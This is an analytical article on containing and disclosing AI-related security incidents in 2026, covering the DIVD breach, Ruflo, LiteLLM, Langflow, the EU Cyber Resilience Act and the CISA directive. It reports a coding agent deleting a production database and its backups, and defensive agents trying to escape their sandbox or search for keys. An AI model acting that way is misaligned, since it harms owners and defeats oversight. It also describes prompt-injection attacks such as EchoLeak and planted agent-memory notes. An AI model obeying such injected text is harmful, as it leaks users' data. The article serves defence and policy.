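The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), whose mostly volunteer researchers find flaws and warn the owners of vulnerable systems, had to contain an attack that used flaws with no patch. On 21 September 2026, an AI agent broke in through Zammad, an open-source helpdesk program. Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* describes two flaws, which together took seconds to exploit. One let the attackers run code without logging in, and the other let them go from Zammad's own account to full control of the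 machine.

DIVD blocked access to its systems once it noticed something odd, according to Xataka's *La IA está rompiendo todas las barreras de la ciberseguridad*. The public case list of its response team, DIVD CSIRT, dates the breach case to 22 September and a separate case on the Zammad flaws to 24 September. Neither flaw had a fix when DIVD described them on 30 September. DIVD told users to move to version 7, where attackers could not exploit the first flaw, or take Zammad offline. Version 7 still contained the second flaw, but outsiders could no longer combine the two to take over the server.

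The attack was only partly contained. The attackers reached other services and copied data, including volunteers' email addresses, which could help someone impersonate DIVD. DIVD's staff credit separated networks and their quick response with keeping the attackers out of deeper systems. Zammad ran under a restricted account, but the second flaw let the attackers bypass those restrictions, so the separation between networks mattered more.

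That is DIVD's own judgement, and the attacker made containment easier. The agent was noisy and clumsy, and once spoiled its own attempt to intercept traffic by guessing passwords at the same time. A quieter intruder might have had days to look for a way across the network boundary. The attacker used AI, but Zammad is not AI software. Network separation works the same way around a model server, but an AI gateway usually needs connections to many other systems, and each connection is a gap in the boundary.

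The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre advised Zammad users to copy their logs before updating, because later information about the second flaw might let them recognise a past attack in those logs. Good records also speed up the rest of the response. In 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, suffered an intrusion involving tens of thousands of automated actions. It used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and work out which credentials the attacker had touched. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face could then replace those credentials first.

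### Damage that outlasts the fix

Ruflo is AI software that coordinates groups of coding agents. On 30 June 2026, researchers at Noma Security disclosed a flaw that let anyone who could reach a Ruflo deployment run code on it without logging in. Within 24 hours, Ruflo's developers released a fix that also locked down the default settings. SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering* reports no attacks, so the flaw is not a known zero-day.

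Ruflo's agents keep a memory, a store of notes that they consult in later tasks. An attacker could have planted a prompt injection there, such as a false note instructing the agents to treat a certain package as approved. They would still follow the note after the patch, because the patch repairs the program but doesn't change the notes.

SC Media relays advice to replace the keys for AI providers, audit the memory and rebuild from a clean image. The audit is the hard part because a planted note can look just like a real one, so the owner needs to know when each note arrived and which task or user produced it. Restoring a dated backup of the memory also works, but the agents lose everything they have learned since it was made. Rebuilding the program alone may not remove planted notes, because many installations keep stored data separately and reconnect it to the new copy.

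The poisoned LiteLLM packages of March 2026 did a different kind of lasting damage by stealing credentials. LiteLLM is also AI software, but its makers had no flaw to patch because the packages people installed were themselves the attack. Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026) dates the attack to late March and attributes it to a criminal group called TeamPCP, but does not say how long the tampered versions stayed available. The group placed a credential-stealing program in the systems where developers build software, took cloud keys and GitHub access tokens, and made money from them by working with ransomware and extortion gangs.

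Removing a poisoned package from the public index stops new downloads, but it doesn't delete copies already on company servers or disable keys that criminals already have. Anyone who installed the package needs to rebuild the machine and replace every key that was on it, even if the package was there only briefly.

Organisations can reduce this risk by waiting a few days before installing new releases, since others may discover a poisoned one in the meantime. But waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so the rule needs an exception that someone can approve quickly. In November, Help Net Security reported another case, a credential stealer in two releases of Microsoft's official agent framework.

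### EchoLeak and repairs by the provider

Microsoft's handling of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the clearest case of containment by a provider. An attacker could email hidden instructions to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could read the email and send internal data to the attacker, without the employee clicking anything. The security firm Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in early 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, disclosed it in June, and said no customers had been affected.

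Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak protected every Copilot customer at once, but they had been exposed for months without knowing it. A cautious company could have stopped Copilot from reading outsiders' emails in the meantime, but only if it had been told about the flaw. Aim Labs found EchoLeak through research, and no evidence of earlier attacks has emerged. If attackers had been using the flaw, Microsoft could still have switched off the vulnerable behaviour for all customers at once, which makers of self-installed software cannot do.

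### Containing jailbreaks and prompt injection

Microsoft could fix EchoLeak because it controlled the application around the model. When a new jailbreak or injection technique works across many applications, a provider can update its filters, suspend accounts or withdraw a feature.

A filter update is the quickest of these and disturbs users least, but attackers can reword their text. The best recent result for detection is the test of Claude Code's auto mode, in which all 720 injection attempts failed. Even a perfect score leaves room for doubt. If an event never happens in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence:

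> 3 / 720 = 0.42%

At that rate, an attacker who made 500 independent attempts would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The true limit is higher because the 720 attempts came from only 72 scenarios, so they were not fully independent. The defence may be strong, but a test of this size can't show that a filter will hold against someone who keeps trying.

Retraining the model is slower and can backfire. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH retrained agents on a larger collection of injection attacks, and in three of four tests the agents became easier to hijack, Help Net Security reports. The article's title suggests a possible reason. Automated testing may find the same injection thousands of times, so a larger collection would add repetition but little variety. Four tests are too few to reject the method, but a provider shouldn't assume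 that more attack examples will give more protection.

Suspending accounts limits how often an attacker can try. If each attempt has a 0.42% chance of success and the provider closes an account after ten failures, one account gives an attacker about a 4% chance of success, but 50 accounts allow 500 attempts. Organised groups can get that many accounts. Help Net Security describes groups linked to China that used scripts to register and cancel paid AI accounts in volume, and a relay service that pooled accounts at several providers. The NCSC recommends slowing down account creation as well as limiting requests, which at least makes new accounts harder to get.

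Suspending accounts also works much better against jailbreaks than against prompt injection. A jailbreaker uses their own account, but an injection attack works through the account of a victim whose assistant has read a malicious page, so suspending it would only lock the victim out. Neither suspension nor a provider's filter has any effect on an open model that attackers run on their own machines.

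Withdrawing a feature is the most reliable form of containment, because it removes the action the attacker wants, and rewording a prompt can't bring it back. Anthropic did this when it removed link-following from Claude after Ayush Paul's demonstration. But a withdrawal blocks only one route of attack. Users also lose the feature, so a provider may hesitate to withdraw it when the attack has only been demonstrated.

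According to Expert Insights, Google's researchers consider the most capable models "highly resilient to direct compromise" and see more weakness in the connectors and libraries around them. This makes containment somewhat easier, because operators can restrict a connector without waiting for a new model.

### Whether software should act before people do

Amazon wants software to respond to the most reliable alarms on its own, with people supervising the results. Its best argument is the speed of the intruder that stole planted credentials from a decoy tool connector. According to Computertrends, the intruder, probably an autonomous AI agent, chose the right tool 348 milliseconds after reading the tools' descriptions, then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, including setting up scheduled tasks that would let it return.

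The agent averaged 7.4 actions a minute. Roth told Help Net Security that an alert may take seconds while the decision to take a production system offline can take an hour, enough time for the agent to repeat the whole intrusion four times. Software that isolated the server within a minute would have prevented most of the 94 actions, probably including much of the agent's work to maintain access. It would not have stopped the agent from stealing the first credentials or testing them within ten seconds. Automatic isolation can therefore make up for slow decisions, but it does not remove the risk of storing too many credentials on one server.

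The Cloud Security Alliance draws a similar conclusion from a briefing with more than 800 security chiefs, some of whom had already suffered such attacks. It counts approval chains that require a person's signature among the hardest gaps to close. It also warns that response tools can slow down or fail when agents attack several sites at once, as Fastly notes, so organisations that rely on automation should test it under load.

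One objection to shutting systems down is that a mistaken shutdown can do more harm than the intrusion. An attacker who learns what triggers a shutdown could also cause one on purpose. Evangelos Markatos, a computer scientist at the University of Crete, says that hospitals must put availability and the integrity of records first, because downtime or altered records can injure patients. According to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) of 6 December, he would isolate old devices that hospitals can't patch and divide up the network. This supports isolating devices before an attack, while clinicians have time to say which connections they need.

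Letting an AI agent choose the response adds another danger. Chertoff Group's *Inside the OpenAI–Hugging Face Agentic Breach* reports that in April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting the company's live database and its backups. The agent was not responding to an attack, so the case is weak evidence about simple automatic rules, but it does show what can happen when software with broad permissions improvises. Amazon's Eric Brandwine told Computertrends that agents used for defence behave badly when given an impossible task, and start trying absurd things such as breaking out of their restricted environment or searching for more keys.

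Each side of the debate over automatic responses is right about some actions. Blocking a server's outgoing connections for 15 minutes is narrow and easy to reverse, so a fixed rule can do it on fairly little evidence. A person should decide whether to delete data, wipe a machine or replace hundreds of keys, because those actions can't easily be undone. John Harmon of Elastic, which sells security software, proposes a similar division in which AI sorts alarms and helps to respond while people make the critical decisions.

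The owner of each service has to decide beforehand what happens if nobody answers the alarm within those 15 minutes. A research server like MONAI Label can stay isolated until morning, but a system that clinicians use during treatment should probably come back online, with a narrower connection and someone on the telephone. A single policy for a whole hospital or company will therefore be wrong for some of its systems.

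### What drills and incident records could measure

CISA urges organisations to rehearse their response plans. In a useful drill, an organisation would place a harmless program on an AI server, let it set off an alarm without telling staff in advance, and record when someone isolated the server, when the last of its keys stopped working and when normal service returned. Running the drill with and without preapproved authority would show how much of Roth's hour goes on asking permission. The program could also try to contact every other system on the network, to test the kind of separation that DIVD credits with limiting its breach.

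An organisation can measure mistaken shutdowns without causing any by running the automatic rule in a recording mode. The software logs each connection it would have cut off but leaves it running, and staff check each entry. By the same 3/n estimate, even 300 days without a mistake would be consistent with a 1% chance of one each day, or three to four a year. A university could accept that rate for an annotation server, but a hospital could not accept it for the system that shows scans during surgery.

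Real incidents involve an opponent who adapts, which drills can't reproduce. For investigators to learn from them, victims would have to publish the times of the first intrusion, the first alarm, the isolation and the attacker's last successful action, along with the steps that failed. DIVD has been unusually open about its breach, but the press accounts don't give the number of minutes between the agent's arrival and DIVD shutting it out. With that number from a few dozen breaches, some on divided networks and some on open ones, investigators could estimate how much data victims lose for each minute of delay.

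## Who should be told of an attack, and how soon

An operator can isolate a server only after learning that it is under attack, and often someone else knows first. A company that runs decoy servers may have seen the attack, or a customer may have reported a concern to the software's maker. That company or maker then has to decide whom to tell. A public warning lets every user take precautions, but other attackers also learn from it which program to examine.

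Suppose that a warning leads a share s of users to protect themselves fully, and multiplies attacks on the rest by m until a fix arrives. The number of victims falls only if:

> (1 − s) × m < 1

If attacks double, more than half of users have to act for the warning to help, and if attacks grow tenfold, more than 90% do. The rule counts all victims equally, although a spy who picks targets carefully may do more harm to each one than a criminal who mines cryptocurrency on thousands of servers.

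### How quickly attackers followed two advisories

Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that the first attack on the Langflow flaw of March 2026 came about 20 hours after the advisory. Four IP addresses sent identical code within 35 minutes, so one person may have controlled them all. Less than five hours after the first attack, a more capable attacker was copying keys from a decoy.

The 20 hours began when the advisory entered GitHub's public database. GitHub's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026) records that the maintainers had already published it on their project's own page on 16 March, so attackers had between 40 and 64 hours to read it. Sysdig also reports that no public exploit code existed, but the advisory itself contained a working demonstration of the attack, so Sysdig seems to have meant code in separate repositories. The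 case is good evidence of how fast attackers use a detailed advisory, but much weaker evidence about a warning that only names a program and tells users to take it off the internet.

When the attacks began, users had no official release with a fix to install, but they could block access to the vulnerable feature or switch it off. Aviral Srivastava, who found the flaw, told The Hacker News (2026) that requiring a login would have broken the feature, which is meant for public use.

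| Date in 2026 | Event | Fix that users could install | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | Srivastava reports the flaw | None | The Hacker News |
| 16 March | The maintainers publish the advisory | None listed | GitHub |
| 18 March | The first attack reaches a decoy | None listed | Sysdig |
| 25 March | CISA lists the flaw, with a deadline of 8 April | A development build | The Hacker News |
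| 13 April | The developers announce version 1.9 | Version 1.9 | Langflow |

Some users who tried to update were misled. The release notes for version 1.8.2 mentioned a fix, and the US National Vulnerability Database listed it as safe. Engelberg and Ouzan (2026) tested that version for the security firm JFrog on 26 March and reported in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017* that the published attack still worked, though a development build stopped it. When Langflow (2026) announced version 1.9, the first official release with the fix, it listed new features but did not mention the flaw.

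The CVE record appeared on 20 March, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), about 37 hours after the first attack. Going by CVE dates would place this attack before disclosure, although the attackers probably learned of the flaw from the advisory.

Scanning began even faster for a flaw in PraisonAI, another agent framework. Clark (2026) reports in *CVE-2026-44338* that a scanner probed one of Sysdig's decoys for the flaw 3 hours and 44 minutes after GitHub published the advisory on 11 May. Again the flaw was already public. MITRE's *PraisonAI ships and generates a legacy API server with authentication disabled* (2026) dates the CVE record to 8 May, so the interval is about 76 hours if counted from then. The scanner confirmed that it could list the server's agents without logging in but didn't start any, which looks more like an attacker (or possibly a researcher) compiling a list of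 targets than an attack.

The record of 8 May already listed version 4.6.34 as the fix. Clark also recommends that version, but writes that 4.6.33 was still the newest in the public package index, which would have left users with no fixed version to install. This detail may have been out of date, because the advisory text in Corgea's *PraisonAI ships and generates a legacy API server with authentication disabled* describes 4.6.33 as the current release on 1 May. Either way, users could switch to PraisonAI's newer server program, which by default accepts connections only from the same machine.

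Both cases support the fear that warnings attract attackers, but neither shows how many attacks a warning adds. Sysdig set up its Langflow decoys after the advisory came out, so they could not have recorded earlier attacks. Sysdig also sells detection software, so it has a reason to publicise the fastest cases. The median delay across all the exploited flaws that VulnCheck tracked in early 2026 was 80 days.

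### What delay costs

On 25 June 2026, Sysdig saw an attacker use another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-55255, which lets a logged-in user run someone else's workflow. The attacker told the hijacked workflows to leak their keys. CISA listed the flaw 12 days later, on 7 July, and gave federal agencies until 10 July to deal with it, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)*.

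Secrecy would have protected nobody during those 12 days, because the flaw already had a fix. Help Net Security reports that the fix was in version 1.9.2, and NewReleases' *Security Release* shows that version 1.9.3 was out by 15 May. An earlier listing would have revealed little to attackers and given users a reason to update. But the published dates don't show when CISA received Sysdig's evidence, so the agency may not have been slow. The harm was probably limited on servers with a single owner, where the March flaw already gave attackers everything this one could. This flaw mattered more on services that several customers share.

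Even the official notices differed on which versions were safe. *Langflow security advisory (AV26-670)* (2026), from the Canadian government's Cyber Centre, listed versions before 1.9.1 as affected, so someone running 1.9.1 could have concluded that they didn't need to do anything.

*VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks on 61 of the flaws first exploited in early 2026. CISA had listed only 12 of them, so an organisation that relied on its list would have missed the other 49. Those 49 were not all secret, since VulnCheck runs its own free catalogue, and CISA lists a flaw only if users have a clear remedy. CISA was the first to report exploitation for 19 of the period's 495 flaws, and 79 different sources were first for at least one. An operator who wants early word of attacks therefore has to follow many sources or pay someone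 who does.

In the MONAI Label case, Amazon discovered the attackers' server 69 days before the maintainers published their advisory. For the last 30 of those days, anyone could read the fix in the public source code, but most operators had not been notified.

### The EU's 24-hour rule

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) has required makers of software and connected devices to report flaws that attackers are using. The duty begins when the maker has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in a system without the owner's permission. It applies even if the flaw has no CVE record or fix, and it covers products that were already on the market by that date.

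| Deadline | What the maker must send |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after learning of the exploitation | An early warning, naming the EU countries where the product is available, if the maker knows them |
| 72 hours after learning of it | General information about the product, the flaw and the exploit, and steps that users can take |
| 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | The flaw's severity and impact, details of the fix, and anything known about the attacker |

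The reports go through a single platform to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national incident-response team, normally in the country where the maker has its main EU office. That team passes them to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. The maker must also tell affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the flaw and any steps they can take. The Act sets no deadline in hours for telling users. If the maker is too slow, the national teams may inform them instead.

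In exceptional circumstances, the team that receives a report can delay passing it on for as long as strictly necessary, for example while the maker and a researcher coordinate disclosure. The maker can ask for a delay. In the most sensitive cases, such as when circulating the details would create an imminent high risk, ENISA at first learns only that a report exists, what kind of product it concerns and the general nature of the exploit.

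The Act treats open-source software more leniently and doesn't cover free software that nobody supplies commercially. It covers "stewards", organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Stewards must report exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in development, but authorities can't fine them. Authorities also can't fine small companies for missing the 24-hour deadline. Many hosted services fall outside the Act unless they are part of a product, so it may not cover an AI assistant that customers use only through a website.

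The Act probably wouldn't have sped up the MONAI Label advisory. Amazon, which doesn't make the program, found the attack one day before the duty took effect. Any duty would have fallen on the maintainers once they heard from Amazon, and only if their project counted as a commercial supplier or had a steward. The Act is least likely to cover neglected research software, which may be the easiest to attack.

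In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports under several EU laws. This would save companies paperwork, but it would not by itself warn users any sooner.

### CISA's directive on repairs

The US directive works at a later stage. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), issued on 10 June, tells federal civilian agencies how quickly to deal with flaws. It doesn't require makers to report attacks, and it excludes national security systems. The urgency of each repair depends on four questions:

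- Is the affected system publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

CISA publishes its answers to the last three for each CVE identifier, so the directive offers little help with a flaw that has no identifier. ExecutiveGov reports that the directive replaced the 2021 one that created the catalogue. The change shortened the deadlines for Langflow flaws. Agencies had 14 days to deal with the one CISA listed in March but only three days for the one it listed in July, so a late listing now delays a much faster response.

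The directive also affects companies. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, is making matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, has urged everyone else to adopt similar policies, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

### Objections to reporting before a fix exists

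Dozens of security specialists opposed the EU's 24-hour rule in an open letter in October 2023, while the Act was still a draft. They warned that government agencies would collect information about unfixed flaws, which hackers would try to steal and intelligence services might be tempted to use. They wanted makers to report only after users had an effective remedy, and within 72 hours of that point.

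The final Act addresses part of this concern. A maker has to describe the general nature of an exploit but doesn't have to provide a working copy, and the receiving team can hold a report back. Some attackers also know the flaw already, or there would be nothing to report, but a leaked report that names the program and the type of flaw could still help other attackers a great deal. Cairn's agents broke MONAI Label's upload feature in 11 minutes without any hint.

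Waiting for a fix carries risks too. Under the letter's rule, nobody would have had to tell the authorities about MONAI Label before the fixed release of 22 November, 73 days after Amazon found the attack. Yet operators could have protected themselves in September just by taking the server off the internet. A rule that ties reporting to a patch makes most sense for flaws that users can't protect themselves against without one.

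The letter also warned that the rule could discourage researchers, whose tests might trigger a report. The final text addresses this by counting only exploitation by a malicious actor. A more practical complaint is that makers know very little after 24 hours and need their engineers for the repair. The early warning is short for that reason, but a volunteer project may not have anyone to write it, and a hasty report can be wrong. Langflow's incorrect information about its fix spread to two large databases even without a 24-hour deadline.

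### Telling a few people first

A defender can tell a limited group instead of issuing a public advisory or staying silent. Different people need different facts, and hardly anyone except the software's maker needs to know how the attack works.

| Who | What to tell them | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The maker | The recorded attack, the affected version and the date of the first trace | The victim's name, unless the victim agrees |
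| Known victims | Signs of the intrusion and which keys to replace | Other victims' names |
| Cloud and firewall companies | A pattern to block | A working exploit |
| Owners of exposed servers | The program's name and how to shield it | The vulnerable feature |
| National response teams | The program, the type of flaw and the number of known attacks | A working exploit |

Senders often mark such messages under the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an association of incident-response teams. Red limits a message to the people who receive it, amber to those who need to know within their organisations and clients, and green to their wider professional community. Clear lets anyone publish it. Recipients follow the labels by agreement, and no technical barrier stops them from forwarding a message.

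The main risk of telling people about a flaw early is that the details will leak. Microsoft runs a programme that gives selected security companies early details of flaws in its software so that they can prepare protection for customers. In 2025, after attacks on its SharePoint software, it investigated whether someone in the programme had leaked details of the flaws. Bloomberg reported in August that Microsoft would no longer send demonstration code to some Chinese members and would give them a written description instead. The attack on the PHP2Shell flaws also came during an embargo, although the attackers may have found the flaws on their own.

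Private warnings also reach only some of the people who need them, and many recipients ignore them. In an experiment reported in *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) notified network owners about security problems. Direct, detailed messages worked best, leading an additional 11% of contacts to fix the problem compared with a group that got no message, but most contacts still did nothing. If a public warning had the same effect, s would be 0.11, and the warning would reduce the number of victims only if attacks grew by less than about 12%. News of an attack in progress may well persuade more people than those messages did. Still, the low response is a reason to prefer private warnings while no fix exists, because they help even when few recipients act, as long as they don't leak.

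A message in September could have given the owners of exposed MONAI Label servers the precautions that the maintainers recommended in November, such as keeping the server off untrusted networks. Those precautions don't reveal the upload flaw, but the program is so easy to break that naming it might be enough to lead attackers to the flaw. To avoid naming it, the sender could have advised research groups to shield all their annotation servers. Once the fix was in the public source code, keeping the flaw secret protected little, so the maintainers should have published the advisory the same day. Better still, they could have prepared the fix in a private copy of the code and released it with the advisory.

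### Reports about flaws without a CVE record

A new jailbreak usually has no CVE record, and neither CISA's catalogue nor its directive covers it. Someone who sees attackers using one can tell the model's developer, but the same wording may work on models from several companies. Those companies may also need to know, as may customers who built products on their models.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI systems, so that developers can reproduce and rank the flaws. It also calls for developers to run disclosure programmes that accept more than conventional security bugs, and to promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Finally, it proposes shared infrastructure to send each report to everyone the flaw may affect, including other developers whose models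 have the same weakness.

The shared routing is the most useful part for attacks in progress, since no single developer can see how widely a technique works on other developers' systems. But the proposal mainly concerns flaws that researchers find. For an attack, the form would also need to include the time of the first known use, the tools the model could reach, and a temporary restriction that customers can apply. For example, an operator can switch off an assistant's outgoing email without waiting for the model to be repaired.

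Some of this infrastructure exists in a limited form. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced that all its members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had agreed to share information about threats and flaws specific to advanced AI. The agreement can warn the largest developers quickly, but it doesn't cover organisations that only use their models, such as hospitals. CISA published a playbook in January 2025 for voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents with the government and other companies. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, modelled on the centres that banks and electricity companies use to warn each other. Such a centre could reach operators as well as developers if small organisations can afford to take part.

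Legal reporting duties cover only some attacks. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it defines by their harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A prompt injection that copies a few companies' email might not qualify. It could still be covered by the Cyber Resilience Act if the AI assistant it targets is part of a covered product, because that law's definition of a vulnerability includes weaknesses without a CVE record.

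### How to test whether early warning reduces harm

Researchers could estimate m by running decoys of AI programs continuously, so that they have weeks of traffic from before each advisory. They could then compare advisories that contain a working demonstration with those that only name the program and the precautions. They would have to control for severity, since maintainers may write more about the worst flaws. They could estimate s by scanning exposed servers repeatedly to see how many owners update or disconnect them after each warning.

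A direct test would measure break-ins. Nobody should withhold a warning for the sake of an experiment, but a group like DIVD can't contact thousands of owners at once. If it contacted them in random order, researchers could compare owners warned on the first day with those warned on the third by later checking both groups for signs of intrusions that began in between. If 5% of the later group and 3% of the earlier group had break-ins, the researchers would need about 1,500 servers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. MONAI Label may not have that many exposed servers, so they might have to combine data from warnings about several programs.

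The EU's reporting platform could supply dates that public records lack. A maker's early warning shows, to within a day, when the maker learned of an attack, and the final report describes the fix. If ENISA published these dates and the date each maker told its users, without naming the products, researchers could check whether attacks have fewer reported victims when users are told earlier. Makers probably hurry most when an attack is already spreading, so researchers would have to account for that.
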